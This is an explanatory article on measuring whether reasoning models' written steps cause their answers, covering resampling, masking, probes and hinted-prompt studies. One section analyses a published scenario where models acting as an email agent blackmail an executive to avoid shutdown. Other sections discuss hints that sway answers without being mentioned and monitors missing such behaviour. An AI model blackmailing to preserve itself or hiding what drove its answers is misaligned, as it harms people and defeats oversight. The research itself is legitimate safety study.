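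How often the reasoning changed the answer varied widely between tasks. It did so more than 60% of the time on the algebra word problems in AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The gain in accuracy from reasoning predicted these differences poorly. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet it changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA. Most of those changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

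In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One problem stated that 24% of TV owners had at least four sets, and the altered sentence changed this to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. On all eight tasks, mistakes changed the answers more than early stopping did, by the researchers' summary measure.

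A forced answer may be far from where the model's reasoning was heading, which creates a problem that Bogdan and colleagues describe. Suppose a solution needs a calculation that the model always carries out near the end. Answers forced before that point will nearly all be wrong, so every earlier step will appear to have no effect, even the one that set up the calculation.

Researchers still use forced answers to find out how early an answer is available. *Drop the Act* (2026) looks for the first step after which the model can give the correct answer, and calls every later step performative. The paper treats this as a question of timing, separate from whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation. But the measure can also get the timing wrong. On a question with four options, a lucky guess after the first step would meet the definition, even if the model needed twenty more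 steps to work out the answer.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores a trace as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer with no reasoning. One limitation it lists is that this tests whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had any influence. A model that has memorized a result but works it out anyway would count as unfaithful, even if its written answer came from the working. Forcing the model to answer without reasoning can't show whether it relied on memory when it did reason.

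### Letting the model write something else

To avoid interrupting the model, Bogdan and colleagues compare two sets of complete rollouts. In one set, the prefix ends with the sentence under test. In the other, it ends just before that sentence, so the model writes a replacement and continues to an answer. The model often writes much the same sentence again, which reveals little about what would happen without it. The researchers therefore keep only the rollouts whose replacement has a different meaning, and define the counterfactual importance of sentence Sᵢ as

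importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

Here A is the final answer when the model continues from Sᵢ, A′ is the final answer when it continues from a replacement Tᵢ, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers use a small network to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. They count two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences. About half the replacements therefore count as different, whatever they contain.

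The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers drew 100 rollouts at each sentence, or nearly 290,000 in total. Each position needs only one set of rollouts, because those that include one sentence also serve as those that leave out the next. The analysis excludes the end of each trace, where more than 98% of rollouts already gave the same answer.

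### Why plans outrank calculations

Bogdan and colleagues also forced 100 answers at every sentence of these traces. Calculations moved the answers most in this test, but under resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty (including backtracking) had the highest average importance. Calculations and recalled facts ranked lower under resampling. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the resampling with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

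Predetermined steps can explain the contrast. Suppose a model chooses between a sound method and a tempting shortcut, then does the calculation its method requires. Of the rollouts started before the choice, half are correct. Once the model has chosen the sound method, 90% are correct, whether they start before or after the calculation. Forced answers at the same three points might be correct 5%, 5% and 90% of the time. Forced answering attributes the whole gain to the calculation, where the result first appears in the text. Resampling attributes it to the choice of method, because rollouts that start there already include the calculation.

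The resampled sentences fit this explanation. When the model rewrote a plan or an expression of uncertainty, the new sentence often had a different meaning. Rewritten calculations more often stayed similar, and they were usually still calculations.

Sampling error is unlikely to have produced the ranking. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure becomes unreliable when few replacements pass the filter, for example fewer than ten. Estimates of KL divergence from small samples also tend to be too high. With ten usable replacements and two possible answers, a sentence that had no effect would score about 0.08 bits on average. But this error should mostly raise the scores of sentences that the model tends to repeat, such as calculations, and those ranked low.

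A greater worry is that the filter may discard the rollouts in which a calculation came out differently. "So there are 19 bits" and "So there are 20 bits" are worded almost identically, so their embeddings may well be similar enough for the filter to count them as having the same meaning. Calculations would then look less important than they are. An analyst could check for this by comparing the numbers in the two sentences directly.

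Bogdan and colleagues use the same rollouts to measure how a sentence affects the later text. They count how often a particular later sentence appears, in the same or similar words, when the earlier sentence is present and when the model has replaced it. In one trace, the problem was to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. The model's later remark that the difference seemed large raised the chance of several further checks by 25 to 32 points.

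Despite those checks, the model's final answer was wrong. It had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. A sentence can therefore strongly influence the text that follows but have little effect on the answer. To know whether the links between sentences mattered to the outcome, a reader also needs the answer distribution.

### A branch the model rarely takes

The formula for counterfactual importance does not include the probability of the replacement sentence. Suppose 90% of rollouts reach the observed answer after the written sentence, and 20% after a replacement with a different meaning. The table shows what happens to each measure as that replacement becomes less likely.

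| Chance of a different sentence | Realised shift | Average branching | Divergence without the filter | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.35 | 0.40 bits | 0.59 bits | 1.97 bits |
| 10% | +0.07 | 0.16 bits | 0.03 bits | 1.97 bits |
| 1% | +0.007 | 0.02 bits | 0.0004 bits | 1.97 bits |

Counterfactual importance is the same in every row. A high score means the written sentence and its alternatives lead to different answers, but the model might write one of those alternatives in only 1% of rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the analyst would then have about one usable replacement, too few to estimate the score. It would help if researchers reported each score with the share of replacements that passed the filter.

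The score is therefore more useful to an auditor looking for rare but harmful branches than to an engineer who wants to know why answers vary from run to run.

The table suggests that the version without the filter may underestimate the importance of sentences the model keeps repeating, although Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate it. If similar sentences lead to similar answers, including them makes the two distributions more alike and lowers the score.

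### Removing the idea wherever it returns

The filter in counterfactual importance applies only to the replacement sentence. A reasoning model that loses an idea at sentence 10 may write it at sentence 14 instead, and the answer will then look as though it never needed the idea. Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea again each time it returns:

1. Resample the trace from the position of the target sentence.
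2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, move to that sentence and resample from there.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. If an idea returns with probability r after each removal, it takes 1/(1 − r) removals on average to get rid of it. That is one removal if the idea never returns and four if it returns three times out of four.

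Once the idea is gone for good, the researchers can compare answers. Their measure, counterfactual++ importance, has the same form as before but requires every later sentence to differ from the target:

importance++(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

This makes it a more demanding test than counterfactual importance, but it adds a bias. The analyst selects rollouts by what the model wrote long after the removal, and that text may be closely connected with the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts end in a threat, and all 60 include a plan to send one. Of the 40 harmless rollouts, 35 contain no plan. Every rollout without a plan is then harmless, so the plan gets a very high score. It would get the same score if some other sentence in each rollout had determined both the plan and the threat.

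### Survival and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to the blackmail scenario, which Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session begins. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

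The researchers used four reasoning models: two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1-0528. They collected 20 traces per model, all ending in blackmail, and drew 100 rollouts at every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

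Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was also very low, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues report that sentences that identify leverage also had higher resilience and importance. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the categories.

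The labelling rules make the low score for survival more striking. If a sentence combined a plan with an emphasis on survival, the labeller had to label it as survival. Some planning sentences should therefore have raised the survival average, yet it stayed close to zero.

For two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of three or four percentage points, which is less than chance alone would usually produce. Two samples of 100 rollouts from the same evenly split distribution diverge by about 0.01 on average, and the filter leaves fewer than 100. The study's low averages suggest that the outcome was already close to certain at many of these sentences, or that the researchers pooled or smoothed their counts. Either way, the averages show no detectable effect, and the differences between 0.001 and 0.003 are meaningless.

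The higher score for planning is harder to interpret because of the bias in counterfactual++ importance. A model seldom sends a threat without first writing that it will, so rollouts with no such plan will mostly be harmless. The same bias makes the survival result more convincing, because selecting rollouts by their later text could easily have created a link between survival sentences and blackmail, but the researchers found almost none.

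### From a small effect to a rationalisation

Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival sentences are post-hoc rationalisations, which the model writes to justify a decision it has already reached. In their discussion, they more cautiously call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about whether current models engage in self-preservation, partly because their measures do not cover what happens inside the model.

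The caution is justified, since a rationalisation has to come after the decision and a small effect doesn't show which came first. If 95% of rollouts were heading for blackmail before the model mentioned survival, the sentence about survival may well be a rationalisation. If the rate was 50% both before and after, the sentence made no difference, but the model hadn't yet made a decision to justify. Researchers could report the blackmail rate just before each survival sentence from the existing rollouts.

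Another difficulty is that other causes can produce the same behavior after a survival sentence is removed. The model still has the prompt's instruction to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and it still has the emails about the wipe. Earlier sentences also remain, because the procedure removes an idea only from the target sentence onwards. If the model wrote about its survival in sentences 5 and 20, testing sentence 20 leaves sentence 5 in place. A model trained to avoid shutdown might also act on that tendency without writing anything about it.

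Even if we set aside the prompt and the earlier text, a small effect would not show whether a sentence influenced one particular trace. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle 80% of the time after writing about its survival. When it doesn't mention survival, it writes about protecting the company's existing strategy and also blackmails him 80% of the time. The survival sentence then has no effect on the blackmail rate, but the plan in a given trace may still have followed from it. To find out, an analyst would have to mask the survival sentence while keeping the plan as written.

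The choice of traces also matters, because all of them ended in blackmail. Steps that push toward blackmail should be over-represented in such traces, which might make survival sentences look more important. But the selection also favours traces in which blackmail was already likely, where another reason can make little difference. For example, a survival sentence that triples the odds of blackmail would raise its probability from 30% to 56%, but from 95% to only 98%.

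The researchers also inserted survival sentences at various points in the traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed, whether the sentences were handwritten or the model's own. This makes it less likely that removal had a weak effect because of where the sentences happened to occur. But if the insertions were all in traces that ended in blackmail, the outcome may again have been close to certain. A stronger test would insert survival sentences into traces that ended in acceptance or a professional appeal, where the risk of blackmail has more room to rise.

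In traces that ended in blackmail, whether the model wrote that it wanted to survive made little difference to the outcome. This does not establish that such sentences were rationalisations. But it does suggest that stopping the model from writing them would probably not reduce blackmail much, and that a monitor searching only for them could miss blackmail that happens without them.

### Handwritten sentences and the model's own

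Lanham and colleagues altered traces with text that the model had not written. Macar and colleagues examined whether this matters, using six kinds of sentence that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, such as doubts or ethical concerns. They inserted sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, they resampled at the chosen position until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning.

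The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The researchers first intervened at the five most important positions in each trace, then found a similar pattern at random positions.

They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan. The table gives the share of cases where the insertion had no effect, then the share where the model changed its plan. The last column comes from a parallel experiment on MATH problems.

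| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored its own sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones, but it changed its plan only slightly more often. The difference in final outcomes is therefore much larger than the difference in the immediate response. A plausible reason is that the model soon returned to its original plan after an off-policy sentence. In their slides, Macar and colleagues say that such text triggers error correction, and that the model ignores or overwrites it. This fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues described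 earlier, in which a small reasoning model nearly always recovered from an inserted false claim if it could continue.

The mathematics results are less favourable to resampling. Handwritten sentences changed the model's plan more often than resampled ones, and the model ignored the resampled ones in almost a third of cases. Resampled sentences still had a slightly higher average effect, 3.84 on a five-point scale compared with 3.49 to 3.59. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. "Wait, let me check that" fits almost anywhere in a solution, while a doubt about blackmail has to concern the model's current plan.

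A language model's next-token probabilities depend on the text so far, not on who wrote it, so the advantage of resampled sentences over handwritten ones must come from their wording and how well they fit. In one example, the model has just written that Kyle's girlfriend might have his passcode. The resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative," while a typical handwritten sentence is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The resampled sentence is a specific objection to the idea just before it, so the experiment compares different content as well as different sources.

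So a model may still be using its reasoning even if handwritten text barely changes its answer, though a large change is better evidence that it does. The errors that Lanham and colleagues inserted changed many answers, perhaps because a four-sentence trace gave the model little chance to correct them.

### Whether one trace is enough

Macar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) call interpreting a reasoning model from a single trace "fundamentally inadequate". Claiming that a sentence caused a decision implies that the decision would have been less likely without it. A single trace can't test that claim because it contains only the case where the model wrote the sentence.

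Chang's DRTC method masks earlier chunks at uncertain points in a finished trace. He argues for staying with the trace the model produced because resampling after an edit often leads to "a qualitatively different trajectory that is hard to compare". He credits this point to Macar and colleagues, along with the objection that editing a trace while keeping the later text is off-policy. Chang and Macar's group therefore agree about the difficulties but disagree about which to accept. Chang also wants a method that works when a trace is unfinished or has no clear answer to count.

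Wei and colleagues raise a related objection, that resampling is less local than their own method, AttriCoT, because it generates new reasoning and so does not measure how one written unit depended on another. They also point out that resampling takes a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues accept that this is the main limitation of their approach and makes it better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring. Chang's method took a median of about 12 seconds per trace with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

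The objection that new trajectories are hard to compare applies more to the reasoning than to the answers. If 80% of rollouts end in blackmail with a sentence and 30% without it, the difference is clear even if no two rollouts share a line. Matching the steps of two different solutions is much harder. Bogdan and colleagues attempt this with embeddings in their sentence-to-sentence measure, which therefore has the weaknesses of embeddings. If the analyst has the run's original random numbers, replaying it with them would keep the altered trace closer to the first one.

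Scores from a single trace have their own reliability problems. Masking gives the same result every time, so Chang's scores have no sampling error, but they depend on his settings. When he selected four uncertain points instead of eight, the median rank correlation between the new scores and the old was only 0.34. The scores' link to the answer is also weak so far. In one test, he partly blurred the highest-ranked chunks, and in 74% of cases this lowered the probability of the correct answer more than blurring other chunks from similar positions. That figure comes from the best of several settings and covers only traces that passed a stability filter.

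Macar and colleagues are right if causal influence means a change in how often the model reaches an answer, because estimating that change requires rollouts. But their claim is too broad if it also covers what the model used to produce an existing answer. In the earlier example, resampling misses the role of the recalled formula because the model could have derived it instead. Masking the formula in the finished trace may show that the answer used it. Chang leaves a direct comparison between his method and resampling to future work.

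## When no single step explains the answer

An analyst can mask and resample every sentence of a trace and find none that mattered much. This may be because the model gives the same answer in nearly every run, or because something in the prompt moved the answer through many changes, each too small to detect. The total realised shift, 1 − V₀, helps distinguish these cases. If the model gives the observed answer in 98% of runs from the prompt, the steps add only 0.02 in total. If it gives that answer in 30% of runs, they add 0.70, and if no step stands out, that 0.70 must be spread over many steps.

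### Answers settled early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early they could predict a model's final answer. They used DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, the researchers made three predictions:

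- A probe predicted the final answer from the network's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning there and took the model's own probabilities for the four letters.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

A linear probe applied to one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers with an average accuracy of only 32%. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 88%. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28%, so the probe's design alone does not explain the 88%.

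On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. The monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which may explain part of the gap.

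In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe favoured option B with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such text performative. Answers settled this early could also explain some of the low True Thinking Scores described earlier.

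Phrases such as "Wait" are a poor guide to whether the model has settled on an answer. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* says that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in traces where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but the detailed results show a smaller difference. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was consistently confident, compared with 4.5% in the others. The researchers also found that these steps did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence.

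An answer can also settle partway through a trace. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, not which answer the model would finally give. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model judge the answer in each part. The probe's input was the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of that part. Across six reasoning models tested on mathematics and logic problems, the probability that a probe scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one ranged from about 0.7 to over 0.9.

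The researchers then stopped DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer reached 85%. On MATH, this cut tokens by about 24%, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Most of the text they cut must have been unnecessary for getting the right answer. In such a trace, an analyst may find large shifts early and almost none afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the probe could partly predict correctness before the model wrote the intermediate answer. Its accuracy rose from about 65% early in a part to 79% at the end. These figures are hard to judge because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct anyway.

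### What a readable answer proves

A model can change its answer even after a probe predicts that answer with high confidence. In another MMLU trace, on a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. An analyst who stopped at the 90% reading would have missed this step, the most important in the trace.

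Good calibration does not solve this problem. If a probe is 90% confident on 100 questions and right on 90 of them, V might be 0.90 for every question, or it might be 1 for 90 questions and 0 for the other ten. An analyst has to resample to find V for any one question. Boppana and colleagues did not, because resampling long traces from such large models takes a lot of compute.

A probe may also be detecting the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict the option the model was about to mention and one to predict its final answer. They first tested Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic puzzles with several candidates. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time,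 against a chance rate of 18.6%.

Han and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU questions. With Qwen3-8B and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, accuracy for the final answer was 63 percentage points above a baseline that always guessed the most common letter. For the next letter mentioned, the gain was only 23 points. The probe could read the final answer even before the model mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, and Han and colleagues do not claim to know which of these differences reversed the result. But the MMLU experiment supports the finding that some answers are readable early.

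Even an answer settled before the trace begins can depend on the text that follows. The clearest evidence comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which tested five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning. On three of the tasks, the probability that a probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case was nearly always above 0.9. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

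The researchers then replaced the trace with an ellipsis, and the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task. When they instead used a misleading trace, every model changed its answer in more than half of the cases on one task, spotting anachronisms, where reasoning improved accuracy least. The models often followed a misleading trace on this task even though they could answer the questions without one.

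This experiment shows that later text can still matter after the model has reached an early answer. It doesn't show how often the models would go wrong by themselves, because a misleading trace is off-policy. In the ellipsis test, as in forced answering, the early answer may be only a backup cause.

Cox and colleagues also tried to change answers by pushing the models' activations along the direction the probe had found. This often worked, and it worked better than pushing in an unrelated direction. In one example, the push towards "yes" led the model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then to answer "yes". But the researchers applied the push at every token of the reasoning, so it also changed the text, and the false statement may have helped produce the answer. The push changed few answers in the one reasoning model they tested. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports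 more success with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before any visible reasoning, its linear probes could predict whether a reasoning model would use a tool, and pushing the activations changed some of those decisions.

### A hint that never appears in the trace

When the cause lies in the prompt, ordinary resampling can miss it because every rollout starts from the same prompt. Macar and colleagues studied this by adding hints that favoured a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, then kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

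They then moved growing parts of the trace to a prompt without the hint, a procedure they call transplant resampling:

1. Cut the hinted trace after sentence i, starting with i = 1.
2. Put the original question, without the hint, in front of these sentences.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for each later sentence.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a blog post about this research, illustrates the calculation with a 30-sentence trace. Without the hint, the model gives the hinted answer in 10% of runs. When it starts from the first eight sentences of the hinted trace, still without the hint, it gives that answer in 30% of runs, so those eight sentences have added 20 percentage points.

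Across the 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more frequent gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint did not immediately reject the reasoning it was given, so the bias was subtle enough to look plausible. The post reports that other models, including the strongest available at the time, often agreed with the flawed reasoning, although they could easily answer the questions when asked directly.

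The hint influenced the model partly by causing it to leave some text out. In the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Masking parts of the observed trace can't detect a doubt that the model never wrote. An analyst can detect such omissions by comparing rollouts from the same partial trace with and without the hint, and counting how often the model stops to reconsider.

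The hint also changed the content of the reasoning. According to the post, the sentences that most raised the rate of the hinted answer were often those whose probability the hint had most increased. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives similar examples from other hinted questions. In one, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which supported the hinted answer without any mention of the hint.

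### What the gradual rise can establish

If a model answers B more often as more of a hinted trace is transplanted, that is weak evidence that the hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning. Almost any model will answer B when given a whole trace that ends by stating B. An unhinted trace that happened to end in B would show a rise too, since steps that favour an answer are over-represented in traces that reach it. A useful control would be to transplant unhinted traces that ended in the same wrong answer and compare the curves.

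To measure how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, an analyst should use a random sample of hinted traces, whatever their answers. Suppose the hint raises the rate of answer B from 10% to 60%. The analyst cuts off each hinted trace before the conclusion, so that the model can't simply copy it, and places the remaining text after the prompt without the hint. If the model then answers B in 50% of rollouts, the text accounts for 40 of the 50 points, and the other ten depend on the hint being present.

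The gradual rise also doesn't show when the hinted model settled on its answer. It might have been nearly certain to answer B from the start, then written an argument that would only slowly persuade a model without the hint. Resampling the same trace with the hint still in the prompt would distinguish the two possibilities, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Sentences kept | Hint removed | Hint kept, answer settled early | Hint kept, answer still open |
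|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 96% | 40% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% | 55% |
| 20 | 60% | 98% | 75% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve without the hint is the same in both cases. Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times with the hint, and those runs already provide the first figure with the hint kept.

Macar and colleagues argue that hinted traces are mostly genuine but biased reasoning, which they call "nudged reasoning", rather than justifications for an answer the model has already chosen. They point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which is good evidence that models don't simply adopt a hint and then justify it. It is weaker evidence about these 40 questions, which the researchers chose because the hint changed the answer. For any one trace, either description could be right until someone measures the rate with the hint in place.

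### Forty shifts of one point

Many small shifts can add up to a large effect that an analyst would miss by testing one sentence at a time. Suppose a trace has forty sentences and each raises the probability of the observed answer by 0.01. Together they raise it by 0.40, for example from 0.30 to 0.70. With 100 rollouts per prefix, the standard error of each estimated shift is about 0.07, seven times the shift itself. The analyst would need about 20,000 rollouts per prefix to reduce the standard error to half the shift.

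The change over the whole stretch is much easier to detect. With 100 rollouts at each end, the estimated rise of 40 points has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

The false alarms described earlier are a particular risk here. Among forty such shifts, the largest will typically look like a rise of about 15 points by chance alone. A simple check is to run a fresh set of rollouts at the sentence with the largest shift, because a shift produced by noise will mostly disappear.

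A hint can cause changes of this size without making any sentence look unusual. The blog post suggests that a hint might raise the chance of some sentence from 5% to 10%, although this had not been tested systematically. If writing that sentence instead of the alternatives raises the rate of the hinted answer by 20 percentage points, the hint adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 point, on average. Forty such opportunities would add 40 points if their effects simply added up. Any one trace would contain only a few of these sentences, and another might contain different ones, so studying one trace closely would give an incomplete picture of how the hint works.

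### Pooling sentences from many traces

In their résumé study, Macar and colleagues dealt with small effects by combining similar sentences from many traces. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared with four names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male, with no other changes. They selected eight résumés for which the model's answers varied, with an average "yes" rate of 46.3%.

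They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name variant. Instead of drawing 100 rollouts at each sentence, they drew only one. They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences:

Effect(C) = average over sentences s in C of [ P(yes after s) − P(yes before s) ]

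One rollout before a sentence and one after it can only give a difference of −1, 0 or +1, which is useless for judging that sentence. Averaging these differences over a cluster of n sentences gives a more reliable estimate. When "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, the standard error of that average is roughly 0.71/√n, or about 7 percentage points for 100 sentences and 1.6 for 2,000.

Most of the estimated effects were small. The clearest result came from sentences such as "But the question is whether to interview", which raised the "yes" rate for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences lead the model to apply a less strict standard because the decision is only about an interview. A sentence saying that one candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 points, perhaps because the skill had little to do with the job.

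Other results are less secure. The sentence "The candidate is John Smith" has no obvious bearing on the decision, but its estimated effect ranged from −2.6 to +1.5 points across five résumés, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The researchers report that calling the candidate overqualified was a common reason for "no", but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the "yes" rate by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four résumés, while "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7 points for another. Effects of one or two points are weak evidence here.

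The study then examined how the candidate's name might affect the decision. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview (r = 0.25, p = 0.004). This correlation matches the direction of the bias in the model's decisions, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between clusters. The p-value is consistent with an analysis of 16 clusters per résumé, rather than the 32 given in the method description.

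A separate regression estimated that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, with significant results for five of the eight résumés. This estimate didn't use resampling. It could be too high if the clusters include sentences that announce the decision, such as "Therefore, the answer is no", because these would appear to account for nearly all of any bias. The resampled effects are better evidence that particular kinds of sentence influence the outcome.

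Pooling also makes it harder for someone such as a rejected applicant to learn what drove one particular decision. A remark about seniority might lower the chance of an interview by ten percentage points in half the traces and raise it by ten in the others, so that its average effect is zero.

### An order for the tests

Resampling from the prompt is the test that takes the least compute, so it makes sense to do it first. If all 100 rollouts give the observed answer, the true rate of other answers is probably below about 3%. Searching for branch points is then unlikely to be useful, unless the concern is a rare and harmful outcome. Masking may still be worthwhile, because the answer can depend on a predetermined step.

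The analyst should next vary the prompt, whether or not the answer was settled. If a hint made the answer nearly certain, resampling with the hint in place would make it look as if the model had favoured that answer all along. The most useful changes are to details that should not affect the answer, such as a professor's opinion, a candidate's name or the order of the options. Each version needs its own rollouts. If removing a detail changes the answer distribution, transplanting traces between the two prompts can show how much of the effect passes through the reasoning text.

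The analyst studies the steps last. With the prompt fixed, the analyst can resample at a few widely spaced points, then add points within any stretch where the answer distribution changes a lot. If the change narrows down to one or two sentences, it is worth running more rollouts and a masking test on them. If it remains spread over the whole trace, more rollouts of that trace will mostly measure the same small shifts more precisely, so it is better to run them on similar sentences from other traces and pool the results.

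## Reading the two results together

Resampling and masking can pick out different sentences of the same trace, and both can be right. The trace about the base-16 number 66666, which supplied some masking links earlier, is a good example to work through in full. The model was asked how many bits this number has when written in binary. Bogdan and colleagues applied all their methods to the trace and published its first 74 sentences, numbered from 0.

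### Why 20 is tempting

Each digit of a base-16 number counts a power of 16, so the decimal value is

6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430

A number has n bits if it is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ and less than 2ⁿ. Because 2¹⁸ is 262,144 and 2¹⁹ is 524,288, the answer is 19.

The shortcut of allowing four bits for each of the five digits gives 20 because it counts the leading zero of the first 6, which is 0110 in binary. The shortcut is easy to trust because it works whenever the first digit is 8 or higher, which covers 8 of the 15 possible first digits.

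### The turn at sentence 13

The model reached the answer of 20 bits at sentence 8. It considered whether the rule always holds, concluded that it probably does, and repeated the answer at sentence 11. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts ending in the correct answer fell steadily. At sentence 13, the model proposed working out the decimal value instead, and the share rose sharply. No sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance than sentence 13.

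Accuracy was still falling when the model wrote sentence 12, where it doubts its answer and suggests either converting the number or checking for a leading zero. Expressing doubt did not help much until the model had settled on a way to check. Someone reading the trace without rollouts would probably still choose sentence 12 as the turning point, because it contains both a sound method and the exact reason 20 is wrong.

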